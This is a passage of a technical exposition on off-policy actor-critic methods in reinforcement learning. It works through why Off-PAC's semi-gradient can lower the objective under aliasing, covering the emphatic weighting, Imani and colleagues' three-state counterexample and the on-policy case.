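Degris and colleagues tested Off-PAC on three problems with continuous states and a few actions. In mountain car, an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill and receives a reward of −1 per time step. In the pendulum problem, the agent applies torque to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. In the continuous grid world, the agent crosses a unit square to reach a goal in the corner. Its movement is noisy, and some areas carry extra penalties. Episodes lasted at most 5,000 steps.

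The behaviour policy chose all actions with equal probability. This makes the pendulum a hard test, because random torques rarely bring it upright, so the log contains few records of the states that matter most.

The experiments used softmax policies on features from tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the state space and describes a state by the cell it occupies in each grid. There were ten grids of roughly 10 × 10 cells. Nearby states share many cells and therefore many parameters, so these policies are not tabular, and the corrected theorems do not cover them.

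The comparison included three methods that learn action values: Q(λ), an extension of Q-learning; Greedy-GQ, which is designed to be stable off-policy; and Softmax-GQ, a version of Greedy-GQ with a softmax policy. Degris and colleagues ran each algorithm thirty times with each combination of settings, such as step sizes, and tested the target policy on a separate copy of the problem at twenty points in each run.

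Off-PAC had the best performance and the lowest standard error on all three problems. Both Off-PAC and Softmax-GQ improved on the random behaviour policy on each one. On the grid world, Q(λ) and Greedy-GQ improved only a little. Off-PAC was the only algorithm that learned to reach the goal reliably there within 5,000 episodes.

These results show that the semi-gradient can work well with shared parameters, even at γ = 0.99, the discount factor in all three problems. They don't show whether the dropped term would have improved performance, because all three competitors learned action values and none followed the exact gradient of J_μ. The features may also have helped. Each cell covered about a tenth of the range of each state variable, so states shared parameters only with their neighbours, where the same action is often best. This is close to the local representation for which Degris and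 colleagues had expected their claims to hold.

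## When does an update weighted by the behaviour distribution lower the objective?

An Off-PAC step moves the parameters by α times the semi-gradient, Σ_s d_μ(s) g(s). If the step is small, J_μ rises when the angle between the semi-gradient and the true gradient of J_μ is less than 90 degrees, and falls when it is more. Imani and colleagues showed that the true gradient differs from the semi-gradient only in the weights on the state gradients g(s).

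### The exact gradient of J_μ

The derivation starts with a single state. As with J_μ, the product rule splits the gradient of v_π(s) into g(s) and a term containing ∇q_π(s, a). The expected reward and the transition probabilities in q_π don't depend on θ, so only the next state's value contributes to the second term:

∇v_π(s) = g(s) + γ Σ_s′ P_π(s′|s) ∇v_π(s′),

where P_π(s′|s) is the probability that π leads from s to s′ in one step. This is the equation for the values themselves, with g(s) in place of the expected reward. So ∇v_π(s) is the expected discounted sum of the state gradients that the agent meets if it starts in s and follows π.

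With one such equation per state, the system is easiest to solve in matrix form. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the vectors g(s), and V̇ the matrix whose rows are the vectors ∇v_π(s). Then V̇ = G + γP_πV̇, and therefore

V̇ = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ G.

The inverse is the same table of discounted visit counts that appears in the tabular proof, here for π instead of π′. The objective J_μ averages the state values with the fixed weights d_μ, so its gradient averages the rows of V̇ with the same weights. Treating d_μ as a row vector,

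∇J_μ = d_μ(I − γP_π)⁻¹ G = Σ_s m(s) g(s), with m = d_μ(I − γP_π)⁻¹.

This is the off-policy policy gradient theorem, and m(s) is the emphatic weighting. The theorem holds for any differentiable policy, tabular or not. It contains no ∇q_π because the emphatic weighting accounts for the term that Off-PAC drops. Imani and colleagues also prove a version for deterministic policies with continuous actions. Their discount can vary between transitions, so they can treat the end of an episode as a transition with a discount of zero.

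### What the emphatic weighting measures

Multiplying the definition of m by (I − γP_π) gives a recursion:

m(s′) = d_μ(s′) + γ Σ_s m(s) P_π(s′|s)

The first part is the state's own share of the log. The second part adds weight from every state that leads into s′ under π, because the values of those states depend on what the agent does in s′. Graves and colleagues point out that this recursion runs backwards in time, from a state to its predecessors, while the recursion for values runs forwards.

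The weight m(s) is also the expected discounted number of visits to s in an excursion that starts in a state drawn from the log and follows π forever. The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose the robot that can't read its battery has γ = 0.9 and a policy that sends "go" 10% of the time, and the battery is high in 20% of the log. The recursion gives m(high) = 4.87 and m(low) = 5.13. The 4.87 is the sum of 0.20 from the high battery's share of the log, 4.21 from earlier periods on a high battery, and 0.46 from earlier periods on a low battery. As shares of the total, the weights are 49% and 51%, compared with 20% and 80% in the log. A policy that rarely sends "go" rarely drains the battery, so an excursion that reaches a high battery stays there for a long time.

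With these weights and the same differences in action value, the exact gradient is 4.87 × 0.681 − 5.13 × 0.204 = +2.27, whereas the semi-gradient was −0.027.

The derivation works for any fixed state weights. Replacing d_μ with d₀ gives the weights η_π(s)/(1 − γ), and thus the gradient of the start-state return. Graves and colleagues cover both objectives with one formula by multiplying d_μ(s) by an "interest" i(s), a non-negative number that sets how much each state's value counts.

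### The effect of a step, pair by pair

To first order, a step of size α along the semi-gradient changes J_μ by α times the inner product of the semi-gradient and the exact gradient. Writing both as sums over states gives

ΔJ_μ ≈ α Σ_s Σ_s′ m(s) d_μ(s′) ⟨g(s), g(s′)⟩.

The error of this approximation shrinks like α². Each term in the double sum describes how the part of the update that comes from records of s′ affects the objective through s:

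- d_μ(s′) is the share of the update that comes from s′.
- ⟨g(s), g(s′)⟩ is an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is positive if a step that raises the expected action value in s′ also raises it in s, negative if it lowers it there, and zero if the two states share no parameters. When s and s′ are the same state, it is the squared length of g(s), which can't be negative.
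- m(s) is the gain in J_μ for each unit by which the expected action value in s rises, including the effect on all the states that lead into s.

Three conditions each guarantee that the sum is not negative:

- No two states share parameters. Every term with s ≠ s′ is then zero, and the rest are squared lengths with non-negative weights. This is the tabular case.
- The emphatic weights are proportional to the log's weights, m(s) = c d_μ(s) with c > 0, as they are on-policy. The sum is then c times the squared length of the semi-gradient.
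- No two states that share parameters have conflicting gradients, so no inner product is negative. For example, aliased states are harmless if the same action is better in all of them.

None of the three conditions is necessary, since a sum with some negative terms can still be positive. But when none of them holds, the sum can be negative, as it is for the robot. Its two states share their only parameter, the probability of "go", and their gradients have opposite signs.

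| Source of the update, s′ | State affected, s | m(s) | d_μ(s′) | ⟨g(s), g(s′)⟩ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4.87 | 0.2 | 0.464 | +0.452 |
| Low | High | 4.87 | 0.8 | −0.139 | −0.540 |
| High | Low | 5.13 | 0.2 | −0.139 | −0.142 |
| Low | Low | 5.13 | 0.8 | 0.041 | +0.170 |

The sum is −0.060. The largest term comes from the many low-battery records, which make "go" less likely and so make the policy worse when the battery is high. A step of α ≈ 0.75 lowers the probability of "go" from 10% to 8%. The formula predicts that this step lowers J_μ by 0.045, and the actual fall is 0.040.

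For two aliased states and one parameter, the danger zone has a simple form. Suppose the gradient is x in state A and −y in state B, with x and y positive. The double sum then factors into

[m(A)x − m(B)y] × [d_μ(A)x − d_μ(B)y].

It is negative exactly when y/x lies between d_μ(A)/d_μ(B) and m(A)/m(B). For the robot, where A is the high-battery state, y/x is 0.30 and the two limits are 0.25 and 0.95. If the battery had been high in more than 23% of the log, the lower limit would have been above 0.30 and the same policy would have improved. The range is wider when the two ratios are further apart, and it disappears when d_μ and m are proportional.

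### States that share only some of their parameters

In a neural network, two states are rarely identical to the policy and rarely independent, so the inner product can take any value in between. Let c be the cosine of the angle between g(A) and g(B). It is −1 for fully aliased states with opposite preferences and 0 for states with separate parameters. Let r be the ratio of m(A)/d_μ(A) to m(B)/d_μ(B), which measures how unequally the log underweights the two states. The sum over both states can't be negative, whatever the lengths of the gradients, as long as

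c ≥ −2√r / (1 + r).

At r = 1 the limit is −1, so no conflict can make the update harmful. For the robot's weights, r is 3.8 and the limit is −0.81. At r = 100 the limit is −0.20, so even a mild conflict can make the update harmful. How much sharing is safe therefore depends on how poorly the log's weights match the emphatic weights.

The limit applies to two states, and weak conflicts can add up over many. For example, state A might make up 1% of the log but have half of the emphatic weight, 5 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, while state B has the rest of both. If all gradients have length 1 and the cosine between g(A) and g(B) is −0.1, the double sum is +4.5, so a step is safe. If 1,000 states replace B and share its weight equally, and each state's gradient has a cosine of −0.1 with g(A) but otherwise involves only that state's own parameters, the double sum falls to −0.40, so a step is no longer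 safe. The 1,000 states barely reinforce each other because their gradients are nearly orthogonal, but their small effects on A all have the same sign.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, study this kind of side effect in deep networks. They use the word "churn" for changes in a network's outputs for states outside the batch of records that produced the update. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, they approximate the change in the action for an outside state s̄ after an update on s by

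⟨∇π(s̄), ∇π(s)⟩ × the slope of the critic's action value in s.

Multiplying this by the slope in s̄ gives the resulting change in value there, ⟨g(s̄), g(s)⟩, with the critic's estimates in place of the exact action values.

Churn can be large. Tang and Berseth cite a 2022 finding by Schaul and colleagues that a single ordinary update to DoubleDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, changed the highest-valued action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer. The figure doesn't measure whether those changes were harmful, and it comes from a network of action values rather than an actor. To reduce churn, Tang and Berseth penalize changes to the network's outputs on a second batch while it trains on the first. This improved learning speed or final performance across several families of deep reinforcement learning methods, which suggests that sharing parameters harms learning in practice. But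 the penalty doesn't change the state weights, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm comes from them.

### Does a local representation or a small discount factor suffice?

Degris and colleagues expected their claims to hold beyond tabular policies if each parameter affects only a few states, or if γ is small. The pairwise formula lets us check both suggestions.

A local representation reduces the number of negative terms but may not remove them all. The robot's parameter affects just two states, the smallest number for which sharing is possible. Suppose these two states belong to a larger problem in which thousands of other states have their own parameters. The other states add only positive terms to the sum, so J_μ may rise for a while. Those terms shrink as the policy in the other states approaches the optimum, while the shared parameter keeps moving the wrong way.

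Locality helps more when the few states that share a parameter are similar, because the same action is then likely to be better in all of them. This third safe condition depends on the problem as well as on the number of shared parameters. Degris and colleagues say in their errata that the weighting by d_μ matters more as the representation becomes less local.

A small γ brings the emphatic weights closer to the log's, since

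m = d_μ + γ d_μP_π + γ² d_μP_π² + …

All the terms after the first have a combined weight of γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.11 at γ = 0.1, 1 at γ = 0.5 and 99 at γ = 0.99. A small enough step therefore can't lower J_μ if the semi-gradient is longer than γ/(1 − γ) times the longest g(s). This condition can't hold when γ is 0.5 or more, because the semi-gradient is an average of the state gradients and can't be longer than the longest of them. At smaller γ, the condition fails where the gradients of aliased states nearly cancel, because their average is short even though the individual gradients are long. Near such points, a small step could still lower J_μ even at a small γ, though the true gradient there is small too.

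The table shows the result for the robot that can't read its battery, with the same log throughout.

| γ | Probabilities of "go" at which a small step lowers J_μ | J_μ if the robot always waits | J_μ if it always receives "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 1.33 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 39% to 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 4.4% to 11.1% | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.4% to 1.0% | 100 | 142 |

For this robot, the update lowers J_μ at some probabilities of "go" unless γ is below about 0.28. The range of such probabilities is widest at a middling γ, but the harm there is modest. At γ = 0.5, a robot that starts anywhere in the range ends up always waiting. J_μ falls no lower than 1.82 on the way and ends at 2.00, as high as the alternative. At γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 the range is narrow, but a robot that starts in it also ends up always waiting, and it loses about a quarter of the available value at γ =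 0.9 and 30% at γ = 0.99. Off-PAC got its good experimental results at γ = 0.99, so a small γ can't explain them.

### No policy need be best in every state

So far we have measured success by J_μ. With a tabular policy, the choice of measure hardly matters, because some policy is best in every state. In many problems with aliased states, no representable policy is best everywhere.

For example, with the robot at γ = 0.5, always sending "go" gives values of 3.33 on a high battery and 1.67 on a low one, while always waiting gives 2 on both. Each policy is better in one state, and no mixture of the two commands is best in both. The objective is higher for always sending "go" if more than 20% of its weight is on the high battery, and higher for always waiting if less than 20% is. The log's weight is exactly 20%, so the two policies tie in the table.

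Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that there may be no single policy that maximizes the value of every state when the agent cannot tell some states apart. In their setting, the agent sees only an observation, which may fit several states, and the policy assigns action probabilities to each observation. They construct a problem with payoffs of 100 and −100 in which two states produce the same observation. The value of one state is highest when the agent always takes action A, and the value of the other is highest when the agent always takes action B.

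Comparing policies by the values of observations instead of states doesn't solve the problem, because there may still be no policy that is best for every observation. Singh and colleagues show this with another example. They define an observation's value as the average value of the states that produce it, weighted by how often the agent is in each state when it sees that observation. Changing the policy changes both the state values and these weights, so the agent can gain value on one observation while losing it on another.

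Aliasing can also greatly reduce the return, whatever the objective. In their simplest example, two states look alike and every step gives a reward of R or −R. An agent that can tell the states apart earns R at every step. If it can't, its best deterministic policy earns R once and −R at every later step, while choosing between the actions at random earns zero on average. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are 10, −8 and 0. The gaps grow in proportion to R, so the loss from confusing two states can be arbitrarily large.

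Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that comparing policies state by state gives only a partial order. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way, so "the best representable policy" is undefined until someone chooses how much weight to give each state.

Both groups reject weighting by start states for tasks that never end, because the agent may never return to the start. They recommend weighting each state by how often the policy itself visits it, which amounts to maximising the average reward. Naik and colleagues also consider arbitrary fixed weights, which include d_μ. They argue that, at a fixed γ below 1, using such weights means evaluating the agent on a different problem with the same transitions but other start states. They accept that this could be useful in some applications.

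Choosing J_μ as the objective is therefore defensible. But an algorithm that weights its updates by d_μ does not maximise J_μ, and Graves and colleagues worked out which objective it follows instead. At the current parameters, the semi-gradient equals the exact gradient of a weighted sum of state values with the weights

d = d_μ(I − γP_π), or d(s′) = d_μ(s′) − γ Σ_s d_μ(s) P_π(s′|s).

These weights change as the policy changes, and they can be negative. A state's weight is its frequency in the log minus γ times the probability of reaching it by taking one step of π from the log's states. For the robot at γ = 0.9, the battery is high in 20% of the log's states and 27.2% of the time after one step of π. The weight of the high battery is therefore 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.272 = −0.045, and the weight of the low battery is +0.145. Sending "go" slightly more often would raise the value of both states, so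 any objective with non-negative weights would favour it. Here the negatively weighted gain for the high battery outweighs the gain for the low one, so the update makes "go" less frequent.

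## What does the failure look like in a three-state problem?

The robot that can't read its battery has a single parameter, so a bad update can only harm the one decision it controls. Imani and colleagues' counterexample has two parameters, one for a state on its own and one for a pair of aliased states. An update that is wrong for the aliased pair also worsens the decision in the other state. Every episode lasts two steps, so the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

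### The problem

Each episode starts in S0, where the choice of action decides which of two states comes next. The episode ends after one more action.

| State | Action A0 | Action A1 |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Go to S1, reward 0 | Go to S2, reward 0 |
| S1 | Reward 2, episode ends | Reward 0, episode ends |
| S2 | Reward 0, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |

Rewards within an episode are undiscounted. The behaviour policy takes A0 with probability 0.25 in every state. Half of all time steps are in S0, and the other half split 1 to 3 between S1 and S2, so d_μ = (0.5, 0.125, 0.375).

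A policy with separate parameters for each state would take A0 in S0 and S1 and A1 in S2. But S1 and S2 are aliased. Let p be the target policy's probability of A0 in S0, and x its probability of A0 in both S1 and S2. The state values are

v(S1) = 2x, v(S2) = 1 − x, v(S0) = 2px + (1 − p)(1 − x),

and averaging them with the weights d_μ gives

J_μ = 0.875 − 0.5p − 0.625x + 1.5px.

| Policy | p | x | J_μ |
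|---|---|---|---|
| A0 everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Starting policy in the main experiment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0775 |
| A1 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Both actions equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| A0 in S0, then A1 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| A1 in S0, then A0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The best policy that the representation allows takes A0 in every state. Its J_μ is 1.25, compared with 1.625 for the best tabular policy, and aliasing causes the difference. Going to S1 is only worthwhile if the agent then takes A0, and going to S2 is only worthwhile if it then takes A1.

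The example does not depend on an odd choice of objective. With aliased states, the best policy can depend on the objective's state weights, as Mambelli, Bongers and colleagues (2024) also note in *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* Here, weighting only S1 makes x = 1 best, and weighting only S2 makes x = 0 best. But A1 everywhere is the best policy only if the weight on S2 exceeds the weight on S0 plus twice the weight on S1. The log can't produce such weights, because S0 always has half of the total. The start-state return is also higher for A0 everywhere (2) than for A1 everywhere (1), in agreement with J_μ.

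### Where the two gradients disagree

Here the parameters are p and x themselves. In S0, the advantage of A0 over A1 is 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1, so the semi-gradient for p is 0.5(3x − 1) = 1.5x − 0.5. The exact gradient for p is the same. No other state leads into S0 within an episode, so the emphatic weight of S0 equals its share of the log, 0.5.

The aliased states pull x in opposite directions. In S1, a rise in x adds 2 per unit of probability, and in S2 it costs 1. The semi-gradient weights these effects by the log:

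0.125 × 2 − 0.375 × 1 = −0.125.

This number contains neither p nor x. Whatever the target policy is, the update makes A0 less likely in the aliased states.

The emphatic weights add the visits that the target policy itself would make from S0. They are m(S1) = 0.125 + 0.5p and m(S2) = 0.875 − 0.5p, so the exact gradient for x is

2m(S1) − m(S2) = 1.5p − 0.625.

At p = 0.9 the weights are 0.575 and 0.425, and the exact gradient is +0.725. The semi-gradient has the wrong sign for x whenever p is above 5/12 (about 0.42).

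The flaw in the Off-PAC proof appears in the same numbers. If x falls by 0.01 while p stays at 0.9, the one-step gain is −0.02 in S1 and +0.01 in S2. The average gain is +0.00125 over the log's states but −0.0085 one step later, so J_μ falls by 0.00725. Because the episodes are so short, the proof has only two steps here, and the second fails because the average gain is negative there.

If p is 0.25, the target policy chooses actions in S0 with the same probabilities as the behaviour policy. The emphatic weights of the two aliased states are then 0.25 and 0.75, twice their weights in the log. The exact gradient for x is −0.25, twice the semi-gradient, so both point in the same direction. This holds even if the target policy differs from the behaviour policy in S1 and S2, because the episode ends there and those choices affect no later state.

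Graves and colleagues also derive the weighted sum of state values that the semi-gradient follows in this problem. The weights are 0.5 for S0, 0.5(0.25 − p) for S1 and 0.5(p − 0.25) for S2. At p = 0.9, the weights are −0.325 for S1 and +0.325 for S2, so the update pushes toward a lower value in S1. They add that p stays above 0.25 throughout training, which would keep the weight on S1 negative. This can't hold to the end, because their reported final policy takes A1 in every state and so has p = 0.

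### From a good policy to a poor one

The semi-gradient for x is always negative, so x falls throughout. While x is above 1/3, p rises because the agent is still likely enough to collect the reward of 2 in S1 to make S1 the better destination. Once x drops below 1/3, S2 becomes the better destination and p falls.

A softmax policy multiplies the gradient for p by p(1 − p) and the gradient for x by x(1 − x). This changes how fast each parameter moves but not its direction. The table shows the result of applying the average update, without sampling noise, to a softmax policy that starts at p = x = 0.9 with a step size of 0.1.

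| Updates | x | p | J_μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| 250 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
| 650 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 1,500 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

J_μ rises at first, and nothing would look wrong during the first hundred updates. At the starting point, the improvement in S0 contributes 0.85² = 0.72 to the rate of change, and the mistake in the aliased states subtracts only 0.125 × 0.725 = 0.09. But p soon approaches 1, where there is little left to gain, while x keeps falling.

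J_μ reaches its lowest point after about 1,500 updates. By then the policy nearly always takes A1 in the aliased states but still goes to S1, where A1 gives no reward. The softmax policy is slow to stop choosing S1 because p is close to 1, which makes the factor p(1 − p) tiny. Once p falls, J_μ recovers and approaches 0.875 as both probabilities go to zero. The final policy is consistent, but it gets the smaller of the two rewards.

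Starting nearer to the optimum only delays the damage. From p = x = 0.99, x takes about 4,400 updates to fall to 1/3, compared with about 650 from 0.9.

### A local maximum that traps exact gradients too

At p = x = 0, the exact gradient is −0.5 for p and −0.625 for x. Both are negative and the probabilities can't go below zero, so the policy that takes A1 everywhere is a local maximum of J_μ itself. Switching to the exact gradient after the semi-gradient had finished would therefore leave the policy unchanged.

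Following the exact gradient alone can also lead to this policy. At p = x = 0.3, for example, the exact gradients are −0.05 and −0.175, and following them raises J_μ from 0.67 to 0.875, where it stops. The emphatic weighting guarantees that a small enough step doesn't lower J_μ, but not that the steps lead to the best policy.

From a good start such as p = x = 0.9, or from equal probabilities, the exact gradient leads to 1.25. The semi-gradient leads to 0.875 from any start with p and x strictly between 0 and 1, because x always falls and p eventually falls too.

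### How much depends on the numbers

Imani and colleagues chose the numbers so that S2 outweighs S1 in the log but not under the emphatic weights. The failure would persist under some changes to these numbers, but not many. If the behaviour policy took A0 in S0 with probability b, the semi-gradient for x would be 1.5b − 0.5, which is negative only for b below 1/3. A behaviour policy that visited S1 40% of the time would push x in the right direction. Raising the reward in S1 from 2 to more than 3 would also reverse the sign.

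When b is 0.25, the semi-gradient fails only if the reward in S1 is below 3, and the reward in S2 can be as low as 0.67. The failure occurs only when the log underrepresents the more valuable of the two aliased states by enough to outweigh its larger reward. A cautious or random behaviour policy could easily produce such a log if that state is hard to reach.

### The published runs

In the main experiment, Imani and colleagues gave the actor exact values so that critic errors could not affect the results. The actor was a softmax on the features (1, 0) for S0 and (0, 1) for both S1 and S2. States and actions came from the behaviour policy, and the target policy started at p = x = 0.9. They ran each update rule 30 times with a step size of 0.1.

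The semi-gradient moved the policy away from the optimum and left it worse than it started. The exact gradient raised the probability of A0 in every state until it reached the optimum. The standard errors over the 30 runs were negligible. Other step sizes gave similar results, which agrees with the arithmetic, since the sign of the update for x doesn't depend on the step size.

Imani and colleagues then repeated the comparison from equal probabilities, again with exact values and 30 runs, and gave each method its best of seven step sizes between 0.01 and 1. The semi-gradient again settled on A1 in the aliased states. They write that it "decreases performance" on the way to its fixed point, but this can only refer to a temporary dip, because the average update takes J_μ from 0.6875 down to about 0.64 and then up to 0.875. The harm in this run is that the learner ends at 0.875 instead of reaching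 1.25. The start at p = x = 0.9 demonstrates the failure better, because there the learner loses performance it already had.

A third set of runs, ten per setting, replaced the exact values with a critic trained by GTD(λ), a method designed to stay stable on off-policy data. The curves were noisier, but the semi-gradient still led to the poorer policy, even with the best combination of step sizes and critic settings, so the failure doesn't depend on using exact values.

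An example from Maei shows that a bad critic can cause a separate failure. It has two states and two actions. Action 1 leads to state 2 and a reward of 1, and action 2 leads to state 1 and no reward, so the best policy always takes action 1. The critic has one parameter, w, and must give state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. With γ = 0.99, GTD(0), the one-step version of GTD, settles on w = −2.08. This makes both values negative, although the agent would earn a reward at nearly every step forever. For action 1 in state 1, the critic's error is then 1 + 0.99 × 2w − w = −1.04. Because this error is negative, Off-PAC makes the best action less likely.

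With exact values, Off-PAC would update the policy in the right direction in Maei's example, because action 1 is better in both states. In the three-state problem, it fails even with exact values, so better value estimates would fix only the first failure.

### The same failure with continuous actions

Many practical problems, such as controlling a motor, have continuous actions, so Imani and colleagues built a version of the problem in which the action a can be any real number. In S0, the agent goes to S2 with probability σ(a) and to S1 otherwise, where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) rises from 0 to 1 as a increases. The reward is 2σ(−a) in S1 and σ(a) in S2. Large negative actions correspond to A0 and large positive ones to A1. The behaviour policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1.

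This version made it possible to test deterministic policy gradient (DPG), in which the actor outputs a single action for each state and the update moves that action toward higher action value. DPG also weights states by their frequency in the data.

The behaviour policy reaches S2 in about 70% of episodes, so S1 makes up about 15% of the log and S2 about 35%. At every action, the reward in S1 falls exactly twice as steeply as the reward in S2 rises. The pull towards negative actions is therefore proportional to 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 and the pull towards positive actions to 0.35. The positive pull is only slightly stronger, but it is stronger at every action, so the shared action is always pushed upwards.

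Imani and colleagues started all actors with zero weights and averaged the results over 30 runs. DPG learned positive actions in every state. When they multiplied its updates by the true emphatic weights, it learned negative actions and overtook plain DPG. By the formulas, J_μ is about 0.70 at the start. It approaches 0.85 if the actions grow large and positive and 1.30 if they grow large and negative.

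A stochastic actor with the true emphatic weights also learned negative actions, but it scored lower than the deterministic one because its actions varied around the mean. A deterministic policy removes this variation, so DPG's actor update doesn't need importance sampling over actions, but it does not correct the state weights.

### The proof that the optimum is not a resting point

The 2018 experiments showed the failure but did not prove it. Softmax policies complicate a proof because they reach a probability of exactly 1 only with infinite parameter values. J_μ therefore has no maximum at finite parameters, and its gradient shrinks to zero as the policy approaches any deterministic policy, good or bad.

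Graves and colleagues solved this with entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward. The bonus in a state is τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), where τ > 0. If an action's probability approached zero, the bonus for taking it more often would outgrow any difference in reward and push the probability back up. They use this to prove that exact gradient ascent with a small enough step converges to finite parameters where the gradient is zero.

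The rest of the proof compares the two gradients for x at such a point. Leaving out the common factor x(1 − x), they are

exact gradient: 1.5p − 0.625 − τ log(x/(1 − x))

semi-gradient: −0.125 − 0.5τ log(x/(1 − x))

The bonus has a coefficient of 1 in the first line and 0.5 in the second, because the aliased states have a total weight of 1 under m and 0.5 under d_μ. Where the exact gradient is zero, τ log(x/(1 − x)) equals 1.5p − 0.625. Substituting this into the second line gives

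−0.125 − 0.5(1.5p − 0.625) = 0.75(0.25 − p).

The semi-gradient can be zero at the same point only if p = 0.25, where the emphatic weights of the aliased states are proportional to their weights in the log.

For the exact gradient to be zero with p = 0.25, the condition for S0 is 3x − 1 + τ log 3 = 0, so x = (1 − τ log 3)/3. The condition for the aliased states is x = 1/(1 + e^(0.25/τ)). As τ grows, the first expression falls and the second rises, so they are equal at only one value of τ. For every other τ, no stationary point of the regularised objective is also a stationary point of the semi-gradient.

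Graves and colleagues give the exceptional value of τ as about 0.278, but the solution to their two equations is τ = 1/(4 log 3), or about 0.228, where both expressions equal 0.25. The correction doesn't weaken the result, since the proof still covers every small τ, where the regularised problem is closest to the original. The exception is also harmless, because the shared point at p = x = 0.25 is a saddle, from which the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. The maximum lies elsewhere, so the semi-gradient moves away from the maximum for every positive τ.

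The two solutions can be far apart. Setting the semi-gradient for x to zero gives x = 1/(1 + e^(0.25/τ)) for any p, so x is always below one half. At τ = 0.1, the semi-gradient solution has x at about 0.076 and p at about 0.0004, while the regularised optimum has both probabilities above 0.999.

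## Why does on-policy learning avoid the problem, and what can still go wrong?

The semi-gradient and the exact gradient of J_μ average the same state gradients g(s) with different weights, d_μ and m. When an agent learns from its own behaviour, these weights are proportional. A step along the semi-gradient then can't lower the objective, even if states share parameters, provided the step is small, the discount factor is constant and the action values are exact. Common on-policy algorithms often break these assumptions.

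### How stationarity aligns the weights

If μ = π, the states in the log have the distribution d_π. One more step of π leaves this distribution unchanged, which in matrix form is d_πP_π = d_π. An excursion that starts in a state drawn from d_π therefore has the distribution d_π at every later step too, and its discounted visits add up to

m = d_π + γd_π + γ²d_π + … = d_π/(1 − γ).

With on-policy data, the exact gradient is the semi-gradient times 1/(1 − γ), so the two point in the same direction. A change that improves the policy at one state can still worsen it at another, but the update weights states the same way the objective does.

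The robot that can't read its battery chooses "go" with probability 10% in this example, and γ = 0.9. Its battery goes from high to low with probability 0.04 per period and from low to high with probability 0.1, so it is high in 71% of periods. If the robot learns from its own log, the semi-gradient is 0.714 × 0.681 − 0.286 × 0.204 = +0.43, and the exact gradient is ten times as large. With the operator's log, the semi-gradient was −0.027 for the same policy and action values.

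Stationarity also repairs the Off-PAC proof for small policy updates, as Degris and colleagues say in their errata. After the agent takes one step with the new policy, its state distribution is no longer exactly d_π, but the difference shrinks with the size of the update. A positive average gain therefore stays positive in the later lines of the proof.

This argument requires a constant discount factor. Imani and colleagues treat the end of an episode as a transition with a discount of zero, so an excursion that starts late in an episode ends sooner than one that starts early. Suppose every episode has two steps, and one parameter sets the probability of action A0 in both. The reward for A0 is 1.5 higher than for the alternative in the first step and 1 lower in the second. Half of the data comes from each step, so the semi-gradient is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.25. The excursion objective counts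 the second step twice, once for excursions that start there and once for those that arrive from the first step, so its gradient is 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = −0.25.

The semi-gradient still points toward a higher start-state return, which rises by 0.5 for each unit of probability moved to A0. In an undiscounted episode, the exact gradient of this return is the sum of N(s) g(s) over states, where N(s) is the expected number of visits to s per episode. On-policy data contain the states in these proportions. For episodic tasks, on-policy learning therefore follows the objective most engineers want, provided the action values are also undiscounted.

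### From small steps to finite ones

For a change of any size, we can take the identity from the tabular proof, v_π′ − v_π = (I − γP_π′)⁻¹ ḡ, and average it over the start distribution d₀. This gives the performance difference lemma, which goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

J₀(π′) − J₀(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s η_π′(s) ḡ(s)

The lemma is exact for any two policies. An algorithm can compute the one-step gains ḡ(s) from the old action values, but the weights η_π′ belong to a policy that nobody has run. It has to use some other weights ν in their place, which changes the result by at most

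1/(1 − γ) × ‖η_π′ − ν‖₁ × max_s |ḡ(s)|,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all states.

In on-policy learning, the natural choice is ν = η_π. For a step of size α, the largest gain shrinks in proportion to α. The distance between η_π′ and η_π does too, because policies that choose almost the same actions visit almost the same states. The error is therefore of order α², which is negligible compared with an improvement of order α when α is small. With fixed off-policy weights, only the gain shrinks, so the error is also of order α and can be as large as the improvement.

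Suppose the robot starts each day with a high battery 20% of the time, as in the operator's log, so that J₀ equals J_μ. The table shows the effect of lowering the probability of "go" from 10% and the predictions from the two sets of weights.

| New probability of "go" | Actual change in J₀ | Predicted with η_π | Error | Predicted with the log's weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | −0.0404 | −0.0454 | 0.0051 | +0.0053 | 0.0457 |
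| 9% | −0.0215 | −0.0227 | 0.0012 | +0.0027 | 0.0242 |
| 9.9% | −0.00226 | −0.00227 | 0.00001 | +0.00027 | 0.00253 |

The step is 20 times smaller in the last row than in the first. The error is about 450 times smaller with η_π but only 18 times smaller with the log's weights, which also give a prediction with the wrong sign in every row.

### Conservative updates and trust regions

Kakade and Langford used this reasoning to design an algorithm, conservative policy iteration. Instead of switching to a new policy π′, it mixes a little of π′ into the old one:

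π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

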